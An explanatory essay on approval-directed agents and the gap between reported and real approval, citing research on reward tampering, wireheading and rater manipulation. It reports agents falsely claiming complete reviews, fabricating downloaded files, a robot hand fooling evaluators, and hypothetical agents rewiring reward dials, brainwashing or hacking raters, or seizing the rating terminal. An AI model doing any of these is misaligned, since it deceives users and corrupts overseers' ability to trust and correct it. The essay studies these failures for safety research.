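# Can an approval-directed agent pursue real approval rather than reported approval?

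## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an AI that picks each action by how highly a particular person, the rater, would rate it. Paul Christiano proposed the design in December 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, available on the wiki Arbital, offers it as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks actions for the outcomes they lead to. Many researchers expected advanced AI to be goal-directed and worried about what would happen if a very capable system had the wrong goal. Christiano wanted to know whether a machine could do useful work without being goal-directed.

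### The procedure

Christiano explains the design with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give every available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer; "rater" means the same role here, whether a person or a system fills it. In the easiest version Christiano imagines, Arthur can consult a system that assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur uses it to predict how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

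A follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, uses V(a) for the extent to which the rater would, on reflection, consider *a* a good action. The approval-directed agent picks the *a* that maximises V(a). A goal-directed agent also maximises a score, but its utility function U scores outcomes rather than actions, so it picks the action with the highest expected U.

Suppose Hugh asks for a cheap train ticket that will get him to his sister's wedding on time. An ordinary ticket costs £90. Three separate tickets for consecutive stretches of the same train cost £60 in total, and the rules allow this. A child's ticket costs £45, and inspectors rarely check tickets on that line. A goal-directed agent whose utility function covers only arriving on time and spending little will buy the child's ticket. Its designer can add a term for honesty, but must then think of everything else the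 function omits. An approval-directed agent instead predicts how Hugh would rate each option after checking the timetable and seeing that he could stay in his seat throughout. He would rate the child's ticket near 0, the ordinary ticket perhaps 0.7, and the three tickets 0.9, so the agent buys the three tickets. The phrase "at length" matters because Hugh would probably take the three tickets for a mistake at first glance, and an agent that predicted his hasty rating would buy the ordinary ticket for £30 more.

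Consequences still matter in this scheme because they affect Hugh's ratings. Christiano says that if Hugh expects one action to turn out better than another, he should rate it higher. The agent's choice also depends on the scale Hugh uses. In an example from the 2014 Arbital essay, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so he crosses. Hugh's ratings correctly identify the best action, but they treat a fatal crossing as no worse than a needless detour. To fix this, Christiano would have Hugh lower his ratings for risks Arthur should not have taken, and penalize a wrong crossing far more than excess caution. If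 a safe crossing earns 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur still expects 0.99 for crossing, and so takes the detour.

Rating actions is also much easier for Hugh than rating outcomes would be. Christiano argues in the follow-up on Arbital that a person might have to become far wiser than anyone now alive to judge a whole possible future. To judge an action well enough to guide the agent, the rater needs to know only what the agent knows. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given Arthur's evidence, not where it actually is. If Hugh thinks about that evidence for at least as long as Arthur can, Arthur does as well by predicting Hugh's verdict as by predicting the diamond's location. However, this requires Hugh to actually have all of Arthur's evidence, which is a demanding condition.

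### Learning to predict the rating

In Christiano's picture, Hugh usually doesn't rate anything; the rating process is hypothetical. Arthur therefore has to predict the ratings Hugh would give, and in practice an agent would have to learn to do this from examples.

The nearest existing technique is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to get more reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. After many trials, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

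Nobody can write a rule that short for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg. A person can often recognise a good result, though, and her judgement can serve as the reward. The obstacle is cost, since a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and no one will sit and score all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second model to stand in for the person. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. From the answers they fitted a reward predictor. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, then the probability that the person prefers the first is

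exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The researchers tuned the predictor to match these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent to maximize predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. The evaluator spent less than an hour making them, while the robot had about 70 hours of simulated practice.

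Developers of language models adopted the same method. They first teach a model to answer questions, then train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to make highly scored answers more likely. Lambert points out that this is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Being trained on ratings doesn't make a chatbot an approval-directed agent in Christiano's sense. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely, but we can't infer from this what the finished system is trying to do. The chatbot and the approval-directed agent do both get nearly all their ratings from a learned model that stands in for people.

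Christiano's design in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, has a learner that proposes an action each time the system must act. About 99 times in 100, the system just carries it out. In the remaining cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AI systems if she wants it. Training pushes the first learner towards actions that would score well if the operator looked at them. Christiano stressed that someone could already write the code for this, although he expected the early results to be poor.

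It is disputed how far the scheme can rely on a stand-in for the person. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, likes the idea of approval direction but doubts the methods Christiano proposed for achieving it, known as IDA. Byrnes notes that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and that a useful amount of AI labour would probably need billions or trillions of such evaluations. A learned stand-in has to make them, and he asks what happens when its judgments differ from the real person's.

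### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Even if Arthur predicted Hugh's ratings perfectly, he would not act as well as an agent can. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are good. If Hugh sees only the lost piece, he won't approve of a sacrifice that wins thirty moves later. Christiano says the quality of the decisions cannot exceed the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. If Arthur is clever enough to know exactly what Hugh will say, he is in effect doing what Hugh tells him to do.

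Christiano's 2014 Arbital essay argues that Arthur is still worth building, mostly because the rating is hypothetical. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs, which for many jobs is the whole point of automation. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on a decision than anyone could in real life, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. And he can rate very small decisions. In chess, he might judge each choice about which line of play the program should examine next, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second and the imagined Hugh thinks carefully about every one, the whole system can play much better than Hugh does. Christiano also expected that such agents could help Hugh become a better rater of their successors, an idea he later developed as amplification.

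He came to see the limit as partly a virtue. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he writes that agents of this type "only have as much foresight as the user", and that this is in some sense what makes them robust, because they don't take actions that nobody can see the point of. He thinks it would be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds.

Even if Hugh is purely imagined, Arthur has to learn about him from somewhere. If the examples come from real people, someone must occasionally carry out the long, well-assisted reflection, or Arthur has nothing to learn it from. In *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano concedes that training would have to rely on fairly short exchanges between people and existing AI systems, lasting perhaps a week. He calls it a big open question whether these would leave a person well enough informed.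 Byrnes argues that the same problem limits the AI's usefulness. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans involving concepts that its present human supervisor has never heard of, and a faithful imitation of that supervisor cannot help it identify which plans are good.

### High ratings for bad actions

So far, Hugh's ignorance has only made Arthur miss some good moves. Christiano expected other failures to be mild as well. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, he argued that if Hugh rated proposals superficially out of apathy, Arthur would merely do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a motive to hide the problem from Hugh.

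Hugh can also err in the other direction and rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it. Christiano raises this possibility in the same essay and adds that an agent which maximises Hugh's approval might find and take such actions. The plain procedure has no safeguard against this, but he suggested that an agent whose internal steps also followed approval would not try to exploit such errors.

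Three years later, his own team at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into a small, harmless instance of this while training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from video. OpenAI reports that in some of the training, the robot put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

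The evaluators reported approval of a grasp that did not exist, and they would presumably have withdrawn it after one look from the side. Their rating is the reported approval, and the real approval is what the rating was meant to convey. A rater error is a case in which the two differ because the rater has misunderstood or missed something. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistaken raters when they fitted their reward predictor, by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but the robot hand exploited a mistake that everyone watching from the same camera angle will make. A reward predictor trained on those judgements learns the mistake too.

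Searching more actions for the highest rating makes Arthur more likely to act on one of Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Arthur has 1,000 possible actions and Hugh would rate 999 of them correctly, the best at 0.9. The last one deserves 0.2, but Hugh would misread it and give it 1. An agent that considers ten actions at random has a 1% chance of picking the misread one, while an agent that considers all 1,000 always picks it. Predicting Hugh's ratings more accurately does not help, because Hugh would in fact rate that action 1. Even if Arthur has all the information needed to see that the action is bad, the procedure still selects it, because it ranks actions only by Hugh's expected rating.

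## What "real approval" could mean

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital contrasts reported approval with real approval but never defines the latter. Reported approval is easy to pin down, because it is a number someone can look up. In the earlier example, Hugh misread an action and would have rated it 1 although it "deserved" 0.2. There are at least five answers to where the right number comes from:

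1. The recorded rating is the number the system stores for the action, however it got there.
2. The present rating is the number Hugh would give on the information that normally reaches him, as he is before Arthur has interfered with him or with the way he gives ratings.
3. The reflective rating is the number Hugh would settle on after thinking about the action for a stated time in stated conditions. Christiano's V(a) is of this kind.
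4. The informed rating is the number Hugh would give if he had all the information Arthur has that bears on the action.
5. Approval for approved reasons, in Christiano's phrase, means that Hugh would approve both of the action and of the considerations that actually led Arthur to choose it.

Four cases show how the possible meanings of "real approval" differ. Hugh rates Arthur by turning a dial, and a computer stores the reading. In the first case, Arthur does sloppy work and rewires the dial so that it reads 1 when Hugh turns it to 0.2. In the second, he brainwashes Hugh into sincerely loving the sloppy work. In the third, Hugh asks him to check forty contracts, and Arthur opens only twenty-five but hands in a polished report saying that he checked them all. In the fourth, Arthur makes a chess sacrifice that will win the game thirty moves later, but Hugh can see only that he has lost a rook.

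| | Rewired dial | Brainwashed Hugh | False report | Chess sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rating | High | High | High | Low |
| Present rating | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Reflective rating | Low | Low, if the earlier Hugh does the reflecting | High, unless he checks the records | High, if he has time to find the win |
| Informed rating | Low | Low, if the earlier Hugh gets the information | Low | High, if he can follow the winning line |
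| Approved reasons | Low | Low, if the earlier Hugh is the judge | Low | High, if he approves of how Arthur chose the move |

Only the sacrifice is good of the four actions, so the recorded rating is wrong about all of them. The present rating is right only about the dial and the brainwashing.

### Changing the dial or changing Hugh

Rewiring the dial is the simplest case because Hugh's opinion of the work never changes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks one of the conditions under which the user expects that function to match the one she intended. In one hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum. They also describe tampering with the function's input,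 as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They use the term "gaming" for cases where an agent collects unearned reward without either kind of tampering, because the function gives a high score to something nobody wanted.

In the brainwashing case, the dial works and Hugh means what he says. We can call his approval unreal only if we treat the earlier Hugh as the authority. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example that shows why this choice matters. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he never wants to see at first but always wants to see once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure −100 by his original judgement and each later one 100 by his new judgement. An agent that maximises the total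 of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

Judging everything by Bob's original ratings gives a sensible answer here only because he has not yet been converted when the system learns his preferences. If he were already a conspiracy theorist by then, the policy that best satisfies those preferences would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovered. Collecting fresh ratings from time to time may not help, since the converted Bob can repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

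Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which ratings count, and find a flaw in each. Using Bob's final opinion leaves the AI free to change him. Using the opinions he would have had if the AI had done nothing allows him to change his mind naturally, but gives the AI no credit for helping him think better. Choosing one set of ratings as the correct one requires the judgement we were trying to define. They also propose that the AI act only in ways that every version of Bob would like at least as much as its doing nothing, but in Bob's case the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

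They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the AI gave Bob piano lessons, which he dreaded at first and then came to love. Few people would call that brainwashing, although his ratings change in the same way. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that a standard mathematical model of an agent and its environment does not settle what counts as tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what the user assumes about it. Calling a rater "untampered" therefore involves a judgement about which ways of changing a person are legitimate.

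### The false report

Arthur's report on the contracts doesn't tamper with the dial or change Hugh's values. Hugh sincerely rates it highly because he believes Arthur read all forty contracts. Protecting Hugh and his dial from interference would not prevent this.

Current AI agents often write such reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files, each small enough for the model to read in full. They checked the logs to see which files each agent had looked at, and counted a file as seen if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed outright that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention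 the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. They warn that an evaluator who credits stated success without checking those records rewards the report instead of the work.

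These figures don't measure how many of the reports were deceptive. Under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Arthur deceives Hugh about a claim if he intentionally causes Hugh's decision, Hugh falsely believes the claim, and Arthur does not believe it himself. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. To test for intention, we ask whether the agent would be content to do something else if the outcome it wanted were guaranteed anyway. If Arthur would be just as willing to hand in an honest report once he was sure of a high rating, he wrote the false one to get the rating.

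*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes cases that come close to meeting all three conditions. Its logs contain lines such as "No results found!", followed by output that no valid source could support. In the worst cases, the agent wrote a whole medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the filename the user had asked for, and then analysed it as though it were a downloaded file. It is hard to argue that such an agent believed it had downloaded the file, but the logs alone do not show what it was trying to achieve. Smyth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining overclaiming without reference to intention. In their usage, an agent overclaims if its final response contradicts the evidence in its own context, whether from dishonesty or carelessness.

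In an honest rater error, by contrast, Hugh gets something wrong, as he does about the rook, although nobody has interfered with him or misled him. An agent that learns from ratings can adapt to a rater's errors, whether the rater overestimates or underestimates its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through simple examples in which the rater sees only a log of the agent's commands. If the agent can keep failures out of the log, the rater will overestimate its work. If the rater is too sceptical, the agent does better by printing far more detail than she wants to read, so that she doesn't underestimate its work.

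OpenAI's robot hand falls between deception and honest error. It gave the evaluators a false belief by moving in front of the object, but training only reinforced movements that scored well, and nothing suggests that the robot had any view about what they would believe. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A secure dial would prevent the rewiring, and access to the logs would expose the false report, but neither would help Hugh see the point of the sacrifice.

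### What the rater has to know

The informed rating is attractive because Hugh would mark down the report at once if he knew which contracts Arthur had opened. It is also a modest standard, which Christiano illustrates with the two boxes on Arbital. The rater needs to know everything the agent knows "and nothing more".

Suppose Arthur heard a rattle from the left box and thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in it. If Hugh heard the rattle too, he will favour the left box, so Arthur will choose it. If Hugh can see through the boxes, he will approve of whichever one holds the diamond. Arthur can't see through them, so he thinks there is a 70% chance that Hugh will favour the left box and still chooses it. Hugh's additional knowledge doesn't change Arthur's choice. But if Hugh heard nothing and prefers the right box because it is prettier, Arthur will choose the right box even though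 he thinks the diamond is probably in the left one.

Hugh's additional knowledge can do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. With the boxes, either wrong choice loses one diamond, but on Christiano's bridge a wrong crossing is fatal and a wrong detour wastes a few minutes. If Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold and rates the best action 1 and the other 0, Arthur will cross any bridge that is more likely to hold than to fall. Even if each bridge has only a 1% chance of falling, an agent that follows this rule at a hundred bridges has a 63% chance that at least one will collapse.

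The problem in this case is Hugh's rating scale. Nobody has tampered with anything, Hugh is sincere and better informed than Arthur, and longer thought would not change his mind about which action was best. Christiano's small fixed penalty for caution corrects the scale. If the penalty is c, Arthur crosses only when the chance of collapse is below c. The earlier rating of 0.995 for the detour sets c at 0.005, so Arthur accepts risks below 0.5% and refuses larger ones.

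Hugh could also set aside what he knows about the bridge and rate the choice on Arthur's evidence. He would then judge whether it was sensible to take a 1% risk of death to save a few minutes. The words "nothing more" matter here because Hugh should judge from Arthur's position if his ratings are to guide Arthur's attitude to risk. Christiano notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

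It is less clear what it means for an agent to know something. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user challenged it, and found that the code discarded every block of database instructions because each block began with a comment. The evidence of the mistake had been in the code all along, but the agent had apparently not noticed it. A rater who shared only the agent's conclusions would have approved of the repair. Christiano's condition is stronger because it gives the rater all the agent's evidence and as much time to think about it, and such a rater would have had a fair chance of finding the fault.

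The information must also reach Hugh without distorting his judgement. Christiano warns that a system that cares about its reward has an incentive to choose actions that mislead or manipulate a person who merely looks at them. He adds that some researchers consider this fatal to the approach. If Arthur writes Hugh's briefing to win a high rating, Hugh may end up with another false report. The research problem of giving a real rater an agent's knowledge in a form she can trust is known as informed oversight.

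### How long the rater should think

More time to think should improve Hugh's reflective rating of the chess move, and of any other action whose merits he could work out for himself. But Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital points out that a very long period of reflection might change what Hugh wants as well as what he understands. Merely thinking harder, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, could lead him to care less about the real world or convince him that he is living in a simulation.

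The result would resemble brainwashing, except that nobody would be doing it, and it would raise the same question about which changes of mind are legitimate. If Hugh thought for ten years and dropped his objection to travelling on a child's ticket, he might have found a good argument, or his views might just have drifted. An agent that predicted his final rating would buy the child's ticket in either case.

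Christiano replies that the reflection should be short. He would ask for the rater's verdict after a few hours' thought at his own desk, with nothing unusual going on. That is close enough to ordinary life that Christiano would not expect the rater's values or beliefs to change much. Short periods are also easier to predict and leave less time for unforeseen lines of thought. He expects to need more powerful and perhaps more exotic raters eventually, but would introduce them gradually.

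This is a good answer to the worry about drift, but it limits which errors reflection can correct. A few hours would be plenty for the contracts if Hugh had the logs. Without them, he could think for a month and still not know which contracts Arthur had opened. The thirty-move attack might take him longer than an afternoon unless he had a chess program. A few unaided hours would be far too little for work that rests on a science he has never studied.

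### Approving of the reasons

Suppose now that Arthur checks all forty contracts and reports truthfully. He may do this because Hugh needs to know what is in them, or because he expects Hugh to inspect the logs. Any rating of the action alone will be the same in both cases. But Hugh might approve of the first motive and be uneasy about the second, because it would give Arthur no reason to be honest if there were no logs.

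Requiring people to approve of an agent's reasons as well as its actions seems too demanding for a single finished job. People are generally satisfied with a plumber who does careful work only because he fears a bad review, and it would be odd to say that they don't really approve of the pipes. Reasons matter more when the same agent will do thousands of other jobs that nobody checks, because they help predict how it will act in those. Hugh could also find the fault in the bridge example by looking at Arthur's reasons. Arthur crosses because crossing is probably the best action, and Hugh can reject that as a reason for risking death even though he rates a safe crossing at 1.

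The chess sacrifice is a difficult case because Hugh can hardly approve of reasons he can't follow. He could still approve of how Arthur looked for the move, or of each small decision about which line to examine next. Christiano accepts that a system made of parts that each follow Hugh's approval may make decisions "too subtle for Hugh to understand", and regards this as an advantage. On that reading, Hugh has to be able to judge the steps that produced the final move, even if he doesn't understand the move itself.

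### Which of these an agent could track

Training on human feedback uses the recorded rating, which is a fact. The present rating is also a fact for any action that someone shows Hugh before Arthur can influence him. For other actions it is a prediction, which developers can check by asking Hugh about a sample. They must still decide beforehand what counts as interference, and hope that nobody has interfered already.

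Having Hugh reflect for a few hours is slow but possible, so developers can collect examples of his conclusions and train a system to predict more. Nobody can collect examples of what he would say after a century of thought, so a system would have to extrapolate from much shorter deliberations, and no one could check whether its predictions were right.

The informed rating can be a fact when an agent's work leaves complete and readable records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that receives an agent's report and the record of the work behind it, but nothing the user said afterwards. They compared its verdicts with their own annotations, and it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms. This was about 13 percentage points more than the same underlying model scored when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector works because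 the logs show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. A chess program, however, may rate a position as winning without having any line of play to show Hugh. The information behind its rating is then spread across the numbers inside a trained network, and the rating Hugh would give if he had that information too is an idealisation.

Approval of reasons is the hardest of the five to measure, because a rater first has to find out what the reasons were. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a rater can read it. But Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these explanations left out what had actually led to the answer. A high rating for the written reasons is then only reported approval, and an agent could get it with an account as polished and false as the report on the contracts.

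## Choosing by the present rater's judgement instead of the future rating

Arthur gains from rewiring Hugh's dial only if he chooses actions by the reading he expects afterwards, and from brainwashing Hugh only if he chooses by what Hugh will think afterwards. If Arthur went by what Hugh thinks of each plan now, he would do neither, because Hugh currently wants a working dial and would like to keep his own opinions. Researchers first worked out this idea for reward functions written in code, then tried to extend it to human raters.

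### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent wireheads if it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the work that the signal is supposed to reward. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a much more intelligent one might realise that it can alter its sensors to always report 1, in which case it doesn't need to play well.

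In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when the designers can write down a function that scores what they want. Suppose they put this function in a box that sends the agent a score. An agent that predicts the score and tries to maximise it will tamper with the box if it can. The remedy is to have the agent score each possible future with the box as it stands today, and pick the future that scores highest. If the agent considers a future in which it has rigged the box to show 1,000, today's unrigged box gives that future no credit for the 1,000. Daniel Dewey described agents of this kind in 2011, and Demski calls them observation-utility agents.

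The hard problem arises when nobody can write the function down. If the designers want the agent to satisfy Hugh, the score has to depend on Hugh, and the agent can change Hugh. Running today's box doesn't help if the box contains the instruction "check how satisfied Hugh is", because the agent could get a high score by brainwashing Hugh into being satisfied.

Demski sees approval direction as a way of turning the hard problem into the easy one. The agent treats Hugh himself as the box. It judges each action by what Hugh would say about it, rather than planning to bring about a future in which Hugh approves. (Byrnes builds on this scheme in his account of human pride.) Demski names two difficulties. The agent needs a learned model of how Hugh evaluates things, and someone has to decide whether to trust that model. An agent that judges one action at a time may also lose out to agents that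 plan far ahead.

Everitt and Hutter tried a different solution to the hard problem. Their agent learns what its designers want from the rewards it receives, but it may only take actions that leave the rewards as informative as before. To check this, it predicts both the reward it will see after each action and the reward it would see if the signal were honest. For example, a chess program that doesn't yet know which positions are winning can't be sure that an honest referee would give it a 1. If it is nearly certain of seeing a 1 after altering its sensors, the two predictions differ, and it has to rule that action out. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Your belief about whether you have milk should change when you see it, not when you decide to look. If you plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you know in advance what you will see, so you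 learn nothing from seeing it.

This agent learns from a referee, though, and Everitt and Hutter assume that the referee always knows the true value of a position. Their setup allows for sensors that misreport the referee's verdict, but not for a mistaken verdict.

### Current-RF optimization

Everitt and colleagues gave the solution to the easy problem a mathematical form. They call it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward that the function Θ gives to a state of the world S. At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise

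R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

It scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force when that state arrives. It can therefore increase its total by improving the states or by changing the functions. A current-RF agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

and scores every future state with the function in force now. Such an agent might do better if Θₖ were more generous, but Θₖ was already in place before the agent acted, so it can do nothing about it.

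Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried this in a small grid world. The agent's task was to collect diamonds, but it could push a word on the grid to make rocks earn reward instead, and there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks, while the current-RF agent left the word alone. The standard agent received more reward, but the current-RF agent collected far more diamonds. The researchers got this result without protecting the reward function from the agent. They doubt that isolating or encrypting it would work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may get round most defences.

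A second grid world shows that judging by the present function can also go wrong. The reward function at first rewards rocks, although the user wants diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also step on tiles that change it directly. The best strategy for a standard agent is to make both rocks and diamonds count as good and then collect both. A current-RF agent that foresees the correction will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because the correction would be very bad by its present function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies the same conflict between following present values and learning better ones, and notes that it can motivate an agent to manipulate the learning process.

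Everitt and colleagues avoid the conflict with an agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its future actions, even though it will switch to the new function as soon as the user corrects it. Because the agent ignores this switch when it plans, it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek her out. It passes her on its way, accepts the correction, and gathers diamonds. For this to work, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, for instance, the agent might want to edit it to convince them that it will cooperate.

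Arthur resembles this second kind of agent. An agent that planned years ahead by Hugh's present standards would have a reason to stop him from reading anything that might change his mind. But Arthur chooses its next action only by how Hugh would rate it, and Hugh would presumably give hiding his books a low rating.

Protecting the function also doesn't protect the information that reaches it. If the function scores camera images, an agent meant to build a bridge can get a perfect score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Today's function will give this plan a high score because its only input is the image. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has put a screen in front of the camera knows that there is no bridge behind it. But whoever writes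 the function must then be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to score well by acquiring beliefs that the function wrongly counts as success.

### A choice that changes the rater

In one version of the design in Christiano's essay on Arbital, Arthur learns to predict Hugh's ratings from ones Hugh has actually entered. Christiano claimed that this Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements. In the discussion that followed in 2014, a reader doubted this and said he thought Arthur looked much like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, except that Arthur looked only one step ahead. The reader asked whether, if some argument would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of Arthur, Arthur wouldn't show it to the person about to enter the next rating.

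Christiano replied that Arthur's choice can affect the rating he receives in two ways. It determines which action Hugh rates, and it may change Hugh. AIXI takes both effects into account, whereas Arthur considers only the first. For example, suppose Hugh rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6, but taking X would make him raise all his ratings by 0.2. A reward maximiser like AIXI takes X, because it expects a rating of 0.7 from X and 0.6 from Y. Arthur takes Y, because he expects Hugh to rate Y 0.1 higher than X with or without the increase.

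The answer is less clear when changing Hugh also changes the order of his ratings. Christiano considers a choice between NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which hacks Hugh's mind. He gives no numbers, so suppose that Hugh normally rates NULL at 0.9 and HACK at 0.1, and that a hacked Hugh would rate NULL at 0.2 and HACK at 1.0. A reward maximiser would get 0.9 from the normal Hugh by choosing NULL and 1.0 from the hacked Hugh by choosing HACK, so it chooses HACK.

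Arthur doesn't let the Hugh in his calculation vary with the action he is considering. Let p be his probability that the Hugh who does the rating is the hacked one. The rating he expects for each action is

NULL: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

The two are equal when p is 0.5, and Arthur hacks only if p is higher than that. Christiano appears to have swapped the probabilities in his comment. He multiplies the normal Hugh's ratings by the probability of a hack, and the hacked Hugh's ratings by the probability of no hack. With those weights, Arthur would hack only if he thought a hack unlikely. But Christiano concludes that Arthur hacks if the probability is high enough, which is what the corrected formulas give.

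If nobody but Arthur can hack Hugh, then p is Arthur's own forecast of whether he will hack. Suppose he starts with p at 10%. He expects 0.83 for NULL and 0.19 for HACK, so he does nothing, and further reflection takes p down to 0. If he starts at 90%, he expects 0.27 for NULL and 0.91 for HACK, so he hacks. Either forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling. Christiano thought it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle it. This is still an improvement on the reward maximiser, which hacks whenever hacking gets the higher rating, but it falls short of Christiano's original claim that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the judgements.

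Demski describes a similar loop in an AI that tries to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate such a society, so it must guess the verdict. Suppose it works out that the society would run a simulation of the real world, including a copy of the AI, and that the copy could escape and take control of the deliberations. The AI's choice would then be linked to the verdict it is supposed to follow, so it could make that verdict easy to satisfy. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of the verdict. The loop could also affect Arthur if the imagined Hugh uses AI assistants much like Arthur to think a decision over.

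### The displaced rater

The probability p can also be high for reasons unrelated to Arthur's own plans. Suppose a thief needs Arthur to open a door so that he can take over the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. The thief plans to use the terminal to give opening the door a rating of 1. If Arthur thinks the thief will probably succeed, he expects a high rating for helping, and his help makes the thief's success more likely. Christiano concluded that the main vulnerability was now to outsiders. He also allowed that Arthur could take the thief's role, if Arthur came to expect that he would get rid of Hugh and reward himself for doing so.

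Christiano suggested two precautions. The designers can make Arthur's actions so small that no single one amounts to a plan for seizing control. They can also define Arthur's rating as the one Hugh would give if the action had not happened. The second precaution prevents Arthur's own hacking from affecting the rating, since a Hugh whom Arthur has not hacked rates NULL at 0.9 and HACK at 0.1. A thief who is already at the terminal could still affect the rating.

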